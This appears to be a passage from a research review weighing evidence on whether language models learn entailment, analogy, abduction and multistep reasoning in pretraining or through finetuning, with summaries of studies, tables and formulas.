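Madaan and colleagues tested base models directly, with lettered answer options. They used six finished models from the Llama 3.1 and Mistral families and also pretrained two models themselves, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens each. Their tests included SNLI, MNLI, the third round of ANLI, and HANS, a set of template sentences designed to defeat simple rules about shared words. (For example, "The judge near the lawyer laughed" contains the words "the lawyer laughed" but doesn't entail them.)

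Without solved examples, all the finished models did rather badly on these four tests. One example helped considerably, and the gains levelled off at around ten. The best models then reached 80 to 90 percent on some tests, though none exceeded 70 percent on ANLI. The larger models also did much better on ANLI than a version of BERT finetuned for the task. A tester who used no examples would have concluded that these models couldn't judge entailment and needed finetuning to learn it.

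The two models trained from scratch developed at very different rates:

- **70 billion parameters.** Accuracy on ANLI began to rise after about 250 billion tokens and passed finetuned BERT after about 500 billion.
- **8 billion parameters.** Accuracy on SNLI, MNLI and HANS never rose above chance in 2 trillion tokens. The finished Llama 3.1 model of the same size did better, which suggests that the ability appears late in smaller models, although the two models also had different training data.

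The training data included some reasoning datasets, so the curves don't show what plain text alone can teach. But memorized test items are unlikely to explain the curves. The team measured how much of each test item also appeared in the training data in runs of eight tokens, and scores barely changed when they excluded items with heavy overlap. This check is less informative for ANLI because overlap was so common.

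The researchers also examined 40 MNLI items that the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, got wrong, and found that all were at least somewhat open to interpretation. During pretraining, the probabilities their own two models gave to the three labels moved closer to the proportions of people who chose each label. But even the finished models differed from people much more than two groups of people differed from each other. Pretraining therefore seems to teach some of the looser human notion of entailment, including a rough sense of which cases are doubtful.

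### Answering without the premise

A model can do better than chance on many entailment tests without the premise. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the words and word pairs in the hypotheses, and it performed well. The words in a hypothesis can predict its label because of how people wrote the data. For SNLI, workers saw a caption and wrote one hypothesis per label. A quick way to write a contradiction is to add "not", and a quick way to write a neutral hypothesis is to add a purpose, such as providing for one's family.

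Suppose that a test has 100 hypotheses for each of three labels, and that "not" appears in 40 of the contradictions but only 5 of the hypotheses for each other label. A model that answers "contradiction" whenever it sees "not", and "entailment" otherwise, gets 40 contradictions and 95 entailments right. Without judging whether any premise entails its hypothesis, it scores 45 percent, compared with 33 percent from guessing.

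Poliak and colleagues found similar patterns in a range of entailment datasets in 2018. The cues also appear when language models write the hypotheses in place of human annotators, according to *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024). Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, so language models may share habits that differ from those of human writers.

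Researchers are still trying to stop finetuned models from learning these cues. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) describes a method that gives less weight in training to pairs that a hypothesis-only model can classify easily. That model was most confident about contradictions, where its strongest cues were "not", "nobody", "no" and "never". Removing the method lowered accuracy on SNLI by only 0.20 points. This difference is weak evidence about whether the method improves judgement, because SNLI's test items come from the same writing process as its training items.

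### Preferring statements that are already familiar

Pretraining also produces shortcuts. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) asked three models whether each hypothesis was true, false or unknown, without showing a premise. They then showed the models the same hypotheses, paired with premises in which they had randomly replaced the verb or relation. For example, the premise "George Bush resided in Texas" doesn't entail that Bush is a politician from Texas. The correct answer was "no" except for the roughly 10 percent of random premises that entailed the hypothesis by accident.

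The models were about twice as likely to wrongly report entailment when they had earlier judged the hypothesis true (1.9 times for LLaMA-65B, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM-540B). They also favoured hypotheses with more common wording than the premise, with ratios of 1.6 to 2.0. Favouring common wording often gives the right answer, because general words tend to be more common than specific ones. Sprinting entails running, and "run" is more common than "sprint". When the correct label conflicted with what a model had already judged true, some models did little better than chance.

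LLaMA and PaLM were base models, while GPT-3.5 had been through instruction finetuning and reinforcement learning. All three showed both biases, so the biases probably come from pretraining, and GPT-3.5's post-training evidently didn't remove them. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) also distinguishes this kind of bias from hypothesis-only cues, which models learn from labelled datasets. The distinction matters when comparing training stages, because a base model and a finetuned model can reach similar scores through different shortcuts.

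### How much of the gain is entailment

Most of ALERT's finetuning examples came from e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with explanations, so its models had many chances to learn the hypothesis-only cues. Two of ALERT's four entailment tests came from ANLI, whose writers kept hypotheses that a model had misclassified, and simple cues should help less there. Part of the gain may therefore come from better judgement of entailment. But Yu and colleagues didn't test their models on the hypotheses alone, so their scores can't show how much.

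The pretrained OPT models in ALERT may also have been too small and too briefly trained to show what pretraining can teach. Madaan and colleagues saw no improvement on ANLI until their much larger model had trained on more text than OPT's entire corpus. ALERT's low starting scores would therefore be expected even if text can teach entailment.

A fairer comparison would give solved examples to both the base and finetuned versions of a model, and use a test that shared cues can't easily solve. McKenna and colleagues made a preliminary comparison of this kind on Levy/Holt, a set of short sentence pairs in which the entailment holds in only one direction. Alpaca and Vicuna, two finetuned versions of LLaMA, performed about as well as the LLaMA base models, except the largest, which did better. This suggests that general instruction finetuning adds little to entailment judgement when the prompt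 makes the task clear. Neither model was finetuned specifically for entailment, so training on labelled pairs might still help.

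## Analogical and abductive reasoning

Yu and colleagues also credited analogical and abductive reasoning mainly to finetuning. Later tests suggest that large models could already solve many analogies before instruction tuning, and that the tuning mostly made the ability easier to measure. There is much less evidence on abduction, partly because researchers use the word for several different tasks.

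### Four kinds of analogy

To solve an analogy, a model has to find a relation in one case and apply it to another. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) tested OpenAI's GPT-3 on four kinds of problem. The story in the table is shortened from one in the paper.

| Kind | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Letter string | a b c d → a b c e. i j k l → ? | i j k m |
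| Matrix | First row 3, 5, 7. Second row 1, 3, 5. Third row 5, 7, ? | 9 |
| Verbal | Love is to hate as rich is to what? (Poor or wealthy) | Poor |
| Story | A hunter shoots at a hawk and misses. The hawk gives him feathers for his arrows, and he promises not to shoot at hawks again. Which story matches? (1) A country survives an attack, sells the attacker computers and receives a promise of peace. (2) A country sells computers in return for a promise of peace, and the buyer attacks anyway. | Story 1 |

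The letter-string problem takes three steps. Comparing "a b c d" with "a b c e" shows that only the last letter has changed. The new letter, e, comes directly after d in the alphabet, so the rule is to replace the last letter with its successor. Applying this rule to "i j k l" gives "i j k m". A more literal solver might instead replace the last letter with e and answer "i j k e". Both rules fit the example, but most people prefer the more abstract one, and the researchers count only "i j k m" as correct.

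Harder versions also change the form of the second string. If it is "i i j j k k l l", the solver has to treat each pair as a unit and answer "i i j j k k m m". Webb and colleagues call such changes generalizations, and their problems combine up to three of them.

Verbal analogies may require much less reasoning than the other kinds. Language models represent words as vectors, and a simple theory holds that the four words of an analogy form a parallelogram, so that

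$$v_{\text{poor}}\approx v_{\text{rich}}+v_{\text{hate}}-v_{\text{love}}.$$

*Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) defends this theory. A model could therefore complete some verbal analogies using what it learned about individual words in pretraining.

### GPT-3 before and after instruction tuning

Webb and colleagues mainly tested text-davinci-003, the newest version of GPT-3 at the time, and compared it with university students. On the matrices, its odds of writing the right answer were 1.88 times those of the students. For example, if the students had been right 60 percent of the time, the model would have been right about 74 percent of the time. It also did better on letter strings, with an odds ratio of 1.76, and matched or beat people on three of four sets of verbal analogies. The students were clearly better at analogies between stories.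 When the matching story involved different characters and objects, the model did not do significantly better than chance.

The team also tested three earlier versions on every kind of problem except stories. These comparisons bear more directly on where the ability came from, since Webb and colleagues describe the four models as follows:

- **davinci** learned only to predict the next token of web text.
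- **code-davinci-002** went through further next-token training on public code.
- **text-davinci-002** started from code-davinci-002 and went through supervised finetuning on prompts and responses.
- **text-davinci-003** started from text-davinci-002 and went through reinforcement learning based on human ratings.

text-davinci-003 did best overall, but code-davinci-002 also did well on matrices and letter strings. It had been through no instruction tuning, so it counts as a base model. Webb and colleagues suggest that training on code helped, because both kinds of problem use short symbols and regular patterns, as code does. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that models learn analogy mainly in finetuning.

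On verbal analogies, by contrast, the original davinci did relatively well, while code-davinci-002 was near chance. Webb and colleagues scored these problems by comparing the likelihoods of the answers, so trouble with writing an answer can't explain the low score. They think code training may have made the model worse at relations between real-world concepts. The two finetuned models did well on both symbolic and verbal problems, but they may also have had more training on ordinary text, so finetuning on prompts isn't the only possible reason for the recovery.

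The finetuned models' advantage probably came partly from how the team tested them. All four versions had to solve the matrices without examples, which is difficult for a base model. Even text-davinci-003 did worse on letter strings when the prompt left out the line "Let's try to complete the pattern" or stated the problem as an ordinary sentence. Webb and colleagues suggest that finetuning made "latent capabilities" easier to evaluate without examples.

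### Unfamiliar alphabets

GPT-3 might have solved these problems because they resembled its training data. In *Response*, Hodel and West (2023) gave it letter strings with a made-up alphabet and larger gaps between the letters. GPT-3 did poorly, while people continued to do well.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made a broader set of changes. They rearranged 2 to 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the alphabet with a list of symbols, and showed the new order in the prompt. They also moved the blank in the matrices, replaced the digits with symbols, and changed the order of the answers to the story problems. The table shows percent accuracy. The letter-string row covers problems without generalizations and combines results from the normal alphabet and all the altered ones.

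| Test | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Letter strings | 75 | 45 |
| Matrices, blank in the last cell | 72 | 81 |
| Matrices, blank in a random cell | 77 | 48 |
| Matrices, symbols for digits | 70 | 79 |
| Stories, right answer first | 78 | 100 |
| Stories, right answer second | 78 | 72 |

On the simple letter-string problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while all three GPT models became much less accurate when the alphabet changed. The contrast was weaker on problems with generalizations, which people also found difficult. The story results are less certain because there were only 18 stories.

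The matrix results suggest that the form of the problem matters as well as its familiarity. Moving the blank lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 33 points. Replacing digits with symbols hardly affected it, although symbol matrices must be at least as rare in its training data as matrices with a moved blank. When the blank is in the last cell, the answer is the next thing in the text, which suits a model trained on next-token prediction. Otherwise, the model has to go back to an earlier gap and use what comes after it. GPT-4 could locate the blank in all nine positions of a simple matrix, so it wasn't merely confused about which cell to fill in.

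Lewis and Mitchell also found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did slightly worse than text-davinci-003 on the original letter strings. They suggest this is because finetuning moved the newer models further from simply completing a prompt. If so, finetuning can also make an analogy test a poorer measure of what a model can do.

### Whether counting was the bottleneck

*Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2024) argues that altered alphabets test counting as well as analogy. One of its problems used a shuffled alphabet that begins "x y l k w b f z t" and later contains the run "q a h v g m". The model had to complete "q a h v → q a h m. k w b f → ?". In this alphabet, v is the 16th letter and m is the 18th, so the rule is to move the last letter forward by two. Since f is the 7th letter and t is the 9th, the answer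 is "k w b t". A model that can't find a letter's position may get this wrong even if it understands the analogy.

When GPT-4 could write and run code, it used the code to look up each letter's position in the alphabet. It then solved 40 of 60 problems whose rule moved one place through the alphabet, and 30 of 60 whose rule moved two places. People did about as well, and GPT-4 without code did much worse. Results were similar on a new alphabet, so the model had probably not memorized the answers.

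The two conditions differed in more than the use of code. Without code, the prompt told GPT-4 to give only the answer. With code, GPT-4 usually reasoned through the problem in writing, and the team asked again whenever it refused to answer. The improvement could have come from the written reasoning as much as from accurate counting.

Lewis and Mitchell reject the counting explanation because a solver needs to know only which letter comes next, not that it is the 18th, and GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time in their altered alphabets. This is a good objection for rules that move one place, but counting could still matter for larger steps. GPT-4 with code got nine of ten problems wrong when it had to extend a sequence by a letter two places on, and in those cases it hadn't used code to check the size of the step.

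Code also didn't help with every kind of rule. GPT-4 failed all 20 problems that required repairing a sequence with one wrong letter, but 16 of its answers followed a different valid rule. Overall, 46 percent of its errors followed a different valid rule, compared with 39 percent of people's errors in an earlier study by Lewis and Mitchell. Such errors don't show an inability to find and apply a rule.

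The dispute is mostly about how robust the ability is, and it gives little evidence that finetuning creates it. GPT-4 had already been post-trained when it failed on problems with altered alphabets, and its score rose without any change to its weights.

Published scores on these tests still come mostly from older models. A review of analogy research, *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), reports that Claude 3 matched people on analogies that depend on word meaning, while GPT-4 and the largest Llama 3.1 model did not. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) still bases its account of letter strings on GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's low scores are a poor guide to how current models would do, because it got them without reasoning in writing or running code, and current models routinely do both.

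### How models represent an abstract pattern

Another way to tell whether a model is using an abstract rule is to look at its internal computations. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this with Llama 3 70B and a very simple task. Each prompt contained two complete examples and an unfinished one, such as "dog tree dog", "cup rain cup" and "moon shoe". These examples follow the pattern ABA, so the answer is "moon". Under the pattern ABB, it would be "shoe". The team chose the words at random, so associations between them can't give the answer. The model was right 95 percent of the time.

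Yang and colleagues traced the work to three groups of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text:

1. **Symbol abstraction heads**, in the early layers, compare the words within each example and mark the third one by its role. "Dog" becomes an A because it matches the first word.
2. **Symbolic induction heads**, in the middle layers, use the roles in the earlier examples to predict that the next word should also be an A.
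3. **Retrieval heads**, in the later layers, find the word that has this role in the unfinished example, which is "moon".

To check that the heads in the first two groups represent roles and not particular words, the team compared prompts such as "dog tree dog" and "tree dog dog". The third word is the same, but its role is A in one and B in the other. They copied a head's activity from one prompt into the other and measured

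$$s=\big(f(c^*)[y^*]-f(c^*)[y]\big)-\big(f(c)[y^*]-f(c)[y]\big),$$

where c is the original prompt, c\* is the same prompt with the copied activity, y is the original answer, y\* is the answer under the other pattern, and f gives the model's score for each answer. If the model favours "moon" by 4 points before the change and "shoe" by 3 points after it, s is 7. A small number of heads in each group had large effects. Disabling those heads quickly drove the probability of the right answer to zero, whereas disabling the least relevant heads had no such effect until almost all were gone.

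The heads retained some information about the specific words, so the mechanism is only approximately symbolic. Yang and colleagues call the model "pretrained" but don't specify whether they used the base or the instruction-tuned version. Their experiment shows that a language model can represent an abstract pattern, but not which stage of training produced the mechanism. The team later found similar mechanisms in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. GPT-2 models, which are small and have only been through pretraining, did poorly and rarely developed symbol abstraction heads.

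A model can have the mechanism even when most of its answers are wrong. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026), the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model was right only 17 percent of the time on ABA problems after one example, but 99 percent after ten. Mostly the same heads were responsible throughout, and their effects grew by up to eight times. When Wessel copied the activity of 16 heads from prompts with ten examples into prompts with none, the share of ABA answers rose from 1 to 56 percent. A prompt with no examples gives no reason to prefer ABA, so the 1 percent is not a failure. But a tester who used one example would have concluded from the 17 percent score that the model could barely do the task. Wessel doesn't specify whether the models were base versions.

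Training small models from scratch gives clearer evidence about where such a mechanism comes from. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained models only to complete ABA and ABB patterns and varied the data. They then swapped the model's internal representation of A for that of B and measured how often its answer switched to the other pattern. A high rate means the model relies on abstract roles.

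| Change to the training data | Less varied data | More varied data |
|---|---|---|
| Different words, from 100 to 500 or more | 5% | Close to 100% |
| Different rules, from 2 to 10 (with 100 words) | 5% | 95% |
| Words that always have the same role, from all to none | Near 0% | 98% |

Many of the models with low rates still answered ordinary test items correctly. For instance, if a word had always been an A in training, a model could learn that instead of the pattern. A simpler network without attention also developed abstract roles when its data was varied enough, so the mechanism doesn't depend on the design of modern language models. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* also reports that analogy depends strongly on the training data, as well as on model size and the training procedure.

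These experiments show that a model can learn abstract roles by predicting the next item, without separate finetuning. Ordinary pretraining could plausibly teach them too, because web text is far more varied than Li and Webb's data. But their models were trained only on the test task, and web text contains such patterns only occasionally.

### What abduction tests measure

The philosopher Charles Peirce introduced the term "abduction" for inferring a cause from its effect, and Gilbert Harman later described a closely related idea, inference to the best explanation. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) defines Harman's idea as inferring a hypothesis because, if true, it would explain the evidence better than its competitors. The conclusion can still be wrong. For example, a car that looks freshly washed may have been standing next to a burst pipe.

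Two common tests present this in different ways. The items below are illustrations.

| Test | What the model sees | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| αNLI | Before: Mia left a cake to cool on the table. After: She came back to find crumbs and a guilty-looking dog. What happened in between? (The dog ate the cake / Mia put the cake in the fridge) | The dog ate the cake |
| TellMeWhy | Omar looked at the dark sky. He put an umbrella in his bag and left for work. Why did Omar take an umbrella? | He thought it would rain |

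In principle, a base model could do αNLI without any finetuning. Write o₁ for the first observation, h for a hypothesis and o₂ for the second observation. The probability that a language model gives to the whole story is

$$p(o_1,h,o_2)=p(o_1)\;p(h\mid o_1)\;p(o_2\mid o_1,h).$$

The first factor is the same for both hypotheses. The second is how likely the hypothesis was to begin with, and the third is how well it predicts what happened next. Bayes' rule multiplies the second and third factors to find the more probable explanation. The second factor is low for a far-fetched hypothesis, and the third is low for an irrelevant one. A model that predicts stories well should therefore tend to choose good explanations, though length and wording also affect the probabilities it assigns.

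TellMeWhy, ALERT's only abductive test, is less suited to a base model because the model has to recognize the question and write an answer that a scorer will accept.

Other work uses the word "abduction" much more broadly. *AbductionBench* (2026) cites research on clinical diagnosis and on finding faults in cloud computing systems. A survey, *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), cites True Detective, a set of mystery stories described in its title as "undoable for GPT-3 and challenging for GPT-4". A model that can explain why someone took an umbrella may still be unable to solve a murder mystery, which also requires keeping track of many clues. Asking when models learn abduction therefore makes little sense without naming the task.

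### Training deduction, induction and abduction separately

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond 'Aha!'*, tried to train abduction directly. They started with instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 32 billion parameters and used reinforcement learning to make three specialized versions of each:

- **Deduction.** The model had to find values that make a set of logical formulas true, or report that there are none.
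- **Induction.** The model had to work out the rule behind a sequence and fill in a missing item.
- **Abduction.** The model received facts, if-then rules and a goal, and had to work backwards from the goal to the facts that support it.

They then merged the three versions by combining their parameters with weights of 1.0 for deduction, 0.2 for induction and 0.1 for abduction. The table shows average scores on seven mathematics, coding and science benchmarks.

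| Model | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 35.3 | 44.6 |
| Deduction only | 36.7 | 48.1 |
| Induction only | 37.0 | 46.9 |
| Abduction only | 36.5 | 46.6 |
| Merged | 37.8 | 48.1 |

Training on artificial puzzles improved performance in other subjects, but only modestly. At 32 billion parameters, the merged model's average score was no higher than the deduction model's. The gain of more than 10 percent cited in the paper's abstract appears on these benchmarks only when a mathematics problem counts as solved if any of the three specialized models solves it. Three attempts would help even if the models had no distinct skills, so a fair comparison would also give the original model three attempts.

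Hu and colleagues also continued with reinforcement learning on mathematics. Starting from the merged model instead of the original raised the average score by 1.2 points at 7 billion parameters and by 1.4 points at 32 billion. Some of this gain could be due to the extra training the merged model had already received.

The results show little about abduction in the everyday sense. In the abduction task, the model might be given A and B as facts, along with the rules that A and B together imply C and that C implies D. To establish D, it works back to C and then to A and B. This is a proof, so no new evidence could overturn it while the facts and rules stand. The model never has to weigh a likely explanation against an unlikely one. Hu and colleagues also didn't test the models on αNLI, TellMeWhy or anything similar. All three kinds of training raised the 7B model's average by 1.2 to 1.7 points,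 so the benefit may have come from something they shared, such as practice at working through a problem carefully.

### What finetuning contributed

The evidence favours the view that finetuning draws out an ability for analogy learned in pretraining, rather than teaching it. code-davinci-002 solved matrices and letter strings well without instruction tuning, and the original davinci did fairly well on verbal analogies. Li and Webb's experiments make it plausible that training on prediction alone can produce the necessary mechanism. Post-training made GPT-3 more reliable across different kinds of problem, though not robust to new alphabets. Results from more than one family of base models would strengthen the case. ALERT's much smaller OPT models may have lacked abilities that GPT-3 had, so finetuning could have taught them something about analogy. However, their outputs on BARD give little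 sign of it.

There isn't enough evidence to say the same of abduction. Learning which events explain others should help a model predict the next token, so pretraining could teach abduction, but this argument doesn't show that it does. The evidence that finetuning teaches abduction is equally weak. ALERT's gain came from one dataset and did not reappear on the abductive task in the companion study. Hu and colleagues started from models that had already been post-trained and tested them on other skills.

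## What supervised finetuning changes, and what changes if the data comes earlier

The evidence on analogy suggests that finetuning mainly makes an existing ability easier to use. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar idea for chat models in general, the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and later training teaches it which format to use with people. Later experiments support this for format, which models can learn from about a hundred examples. But scores on multistep problems keep rising with thousands of examples, and models that saw worked reasoning in pretraining score well above a model that saw it only afterwards.

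### One thousand examples

To test their hypothesis, Zhou and colleagues finetuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens in all, without reinforcement learning. They took 750 of the examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a creative writing forum on Reddit, and wrote most of the rest themselves in the style of a helpful assistant.

People then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other systems. They judged LIMA's answer to be as good or better in 43 percent of comparisons with GPT-4 and 65 percent with text-davinci-003, the most heavily finetuned of the GPT-3 models in Webb and colleagues' analogy tests. LIMA also tended to beat a model finetuned from the same base on 52,000 examples.

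This is good evidence that a small dataset can teach a strong base model to hold a conversation. It is weak evidence about reasoning, because the prompts were requests for things like recipes and parenting advice, and the raters chose the answer they preferred. Of the 50 prompts Zhou and colleagues examined, 43 resembled a training example in format.

### How scores grow with more examples

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the same idea on tasks that can be scored objectively. They finetuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on increasing numbers of examples, then tested the models without solved examples in the prompt. One task used multihop questions, such as what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. To answer, the model first has to identify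 her as Shirley Temple.

They found that scores roughly followed the curve

$$P=a\,D^{1/b},$$

where P is the percentage score, D is the number of finetuning examples, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. A larger b means slower growth. The table shows the fitted constants for Llama 3 8B and the scores they imply.

| Task | a | b | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | Full training set |
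|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 19.47 | 7.66 | 36% | 48% | 62% (7,500 examples) |
| Multihop questions | 11.54 | 7.77 | 21% | 28% | 32% (2,700) |
| Programming | 27.14 | 23.43 | 33% | 36% | 40% (10,000) |
| Instructions with constraints | 31.06 | 11.90 | 46% | 56% | 64% (5,000) |

On word problems, training on ten times as many examples multiplies the score by about 1.35. The curve is only a rough summary, since it starts at zero and would eventually pass 100 percent. It implies a score of 28 percent on multihop questions after 1,000 examples, but the team separately reports 36 percent, on a test of only 100 questions.

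The base model matters at least as much as the number of examples. The curves imply that the Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters would score 53 percent on word problems after 100 examples, while the one with 8 billion would score 47 percent after 1,000.

To separate style from reasoning, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the errors in each wrong answer. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors continued to fall. The total number of wrong answers also tracked reasoning errors (r² = 0.98 for mathematics) more closely than formatting errors (0.93). These correlations are weak evidence, because they rest on four versions of the model and GPT-4o looked for errors only in answers that were already wrong. The earlier levelling-off of formatting errors is more informative.

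Llama 3 8B solved 14.7 percent of the GSM8K test after finetuning on LIMA's 1,000 examples and 46.5 percent after finetuning on 1,000 word problems instead. Yet GPT-4o, judging quality, preferred the LIMA version's answers 84.4 percent of the time. Ratings of chat answers are therefore a poor test of whether finetuning has taught a model to reason.

These results don't show that finetuning created the ability to solve word problems. In Ettinger and colleagues' tests, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, a model closely related to Llama 3 8B, scored 56.4 percent on GSM8K. That is higher than Llama 3 8B scored after 1,000 examples and not far below what the curve gives for all 7,500, though the models and test settings differ. Much of the growth in the table could therefore be a gradual return to what the base model can do with a better prompt. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for this when they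 write that models may improve their reasoning "or learn to apply it effectively".

Their test with recent news gives better evidence that finetuning adds more than a chat format. They wrote multihop questions about 100 events from after the model's training data ended. The answer to one question is the father of the artist with Spotify's most streamed song of 2023. They put the relevant event in the prompt, so the model had to supply only the second step.

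| Model | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Base model | 34 |
| After finetuning on LIMA's examples | 48 |
| After finetuning on older multihop questions | 71 |

Training on multihop questions helped much more than general training in answering questions. It may have taught the model to combine two facts, or only to write down the first fact before looking for the second, but either skill would be useful on new questions.

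Part of the disagreement is about what "superficial" means. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) notes that supporters of the hypothesis have used the word to mean that adaptation needs few examples, few changed parameters or only a good prompt. It proposes measuring the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score using the model. Strong performance is possible with a pretrained model, but the program typically has to be megabytes to gigabytes long. After post-training, a far shorter program is enough. On this view, post-training makes it much easier to reach performance that pretraining already made possible, which is close to the distinction between acquisition and elicitation.

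### Finetuning as a substitute for examples in the prompt

In-context learning means picking up a task from solved examples in the prompt, without any change to the weights. In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (2023), Lu and colleagues argue that instruction tuning lets a model use this ability when the prompt contains only an instruction. If so, a model that solves a reasoning task without examples hasn't necessarily learned a separate reasoning skill.

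Some evidence suggests that other abilities depend on in-context learning. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes experiments in which Elhady and colleagues adapted models to a new language through further pretraining. When the mix of languages changed abruptly, in-context learning could collapse almost entirely within 2,000 training steps. The models still learned to predict text in the new language, but the collapse kept them from learning to do other tasks in it.

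The entailment results fit this account less well. On all five of Wei and colleagues' entailment tests, FLAN did better without examples in the prompt than its base model did with them. If instruction tuning only replaced those examples, the two should have done about equally well. FLAN's training on related reading tasks may be part of the reason for the difference.

### Finetuning models that still score at chance

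A base model can score no better than chance on a task until its pretraining has gone far enough, after which the score begins to rise. Researchers call this emergence. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, describe it with

$$\text{score}=A\max(E-L,\,0)+B,$$

where L is the model's pretraining loss, E is the loss at which the score starts to rise, B is the score before that point, and A is how fast it rises afterwards. A lower loss means a better model. On GSM8K, for instance, E was about 1.98 when the prompt contained solved examples, so a model with a loss of 2.05 would still be near the floor.

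Snell and colleagues tested intermediate checkpoints of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, first with solved examples and then after finetuning on the task. Their tasks were GSM8K, MMLU, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, which asks whether sentences are grammatical. Finetuning shifted emergence towards weaker models, and more finetuning data shifted it further. The team modelled the shift as

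$$E(D)=k\,(\log D)^{\alpha}+C,$$

where D is the number of finetuning examples and k, α and C are fitted constants. They fitted this to the 3B checkpoints, none of which did much better than chance with prompting alone. They then set D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt to predict when larger models would begin to succeed without finetuning. The predictions were within 0.1 of the true loss on all four tasks.

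A chance-level score on a prompted test is therefore poor evidence that a model learned nothing relevant in pretraining. Two checkpoints can both score at chance even when one is much closer to being able to do the task, and finetuning can reveal the difference. This applies even to CommonsenseQA, which tests a skill that models seem to learn mostly in pretraining. It also weakens one of ALERT's inferences, because we would expect a small OPT model to score low and then improve with finetuning if pretraining had taught it part of the skill.

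Pretraining is clearly necessary, since the weakest checkpoints still scored close to what guessing would give on GSM8K and MMLU after finetuning on all the data. But the experiment doesn't show that the ability was fully present before finetuning, because more examples would also move the point of emergence if they were teaching the task.

Two further tests on MMLU help to narrow down what finetuning does:

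- **A very small change to the weights was enough.** The team used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights fixed and adds a restricted correction to each weight matrix. In its smallest form, the correction to a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has 8,192 adjustable numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in the matrix. This shifted emergence about as far as full finetuning did.
- **Changing only the input was not enough.** Five solved examples in the prompt worked no better than none at shifting emergence. Nor did prefix tuning, which trains a short sequence of vectors to place before the prompt.

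The LoRA result suggests that the models needed only a small adjustment, which is consistent with finetuning eliciting an ability. But if finetuning only told a model which task it was doing, the examples or the trained prefix should have helped too. Snell and colleagues note that hundreds or thousands of examples in the prompt might do more. They leave open whether finetuning brings out a latent ability or speeds up a change that further pretraining would have produced.

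### Moving reasoning data into pretraining

Finetuning experiments start from a finished base model, so they can't show what would have happened if the same kind of data had come earlier. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, trained four models with 8 billion parameters from scratch to find out. Each model trained on 1 trillion tokens. One saw only a general corpus, which already included mathematics and code. For the other three, a fifth of the tokens came from questions with worked answers, drawn from one or both of two collections:

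- **The diverse collection** had 336 billion tokens of mathematics, code, science and general reasoning, of mixed quality.
- **The curated collection** had 1.2 million examples with long reasoning written by strong models, and 71 percent of it was mathematics.

The team then finetuned all four models on the curated collection. The table shows average percentage scores. The tests after finetuning were harder, so the first two columns of scores can't be compared with each other. The overall score after finetuning also includes an instruction-following test.

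| Reasoning data in pretraining | Before finetuning | After finetuning | Mathematics | Science | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 | 42.8 | 35.8 | 10.5 |
| None, with twice the finetuning data | – | 34.0 | 48.1 | 40.7 | 14.6 |
| Curated | 55.0 | 37.3 | 50.5 | 40.0 | 24.8 |
| Diverse | 64.1 | 46.7 | 60.8 | 50.7 | 28.6 |
| Both | 64.1 | 51.0 | 64.7 | 53.7 | 35.6 |

Akter and colleagues conclude that finetuning can't make up for a lack of reasoning data in pretraining. Even after twice as much finetuning, the model pretrained without such data scored 3.3 points below the weakest of the others and about 17 points below the strongest. After reinforcement learning, the model without early reasoning data still trailed, averaging 37.9 percent on eight benchmarks compared with 56.7 percent for the model pretrained on both collections.

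The large advantage of the models with diverse data is hard to dismiss, but the evidence against catching up through extra finetuning is weaker than the conclusion implies. Most of the 3.3-point gap comes from one programming benchmark, and in science the model with extra finetuning was slightly ahead of the one pretrained on the curated collection. The team also tried only one increase in finetuning data, so the results don't show where the gains would stop.

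The paper's figure of 7.4 points for the gain from extra finetuning is probably too high. The starting score of 26.6 seems to be an average over three finetuning datasets, because the corresponding score for the other models is exactly such an average. The gain over the model finetuned once on the curated collection is 4.1 points.

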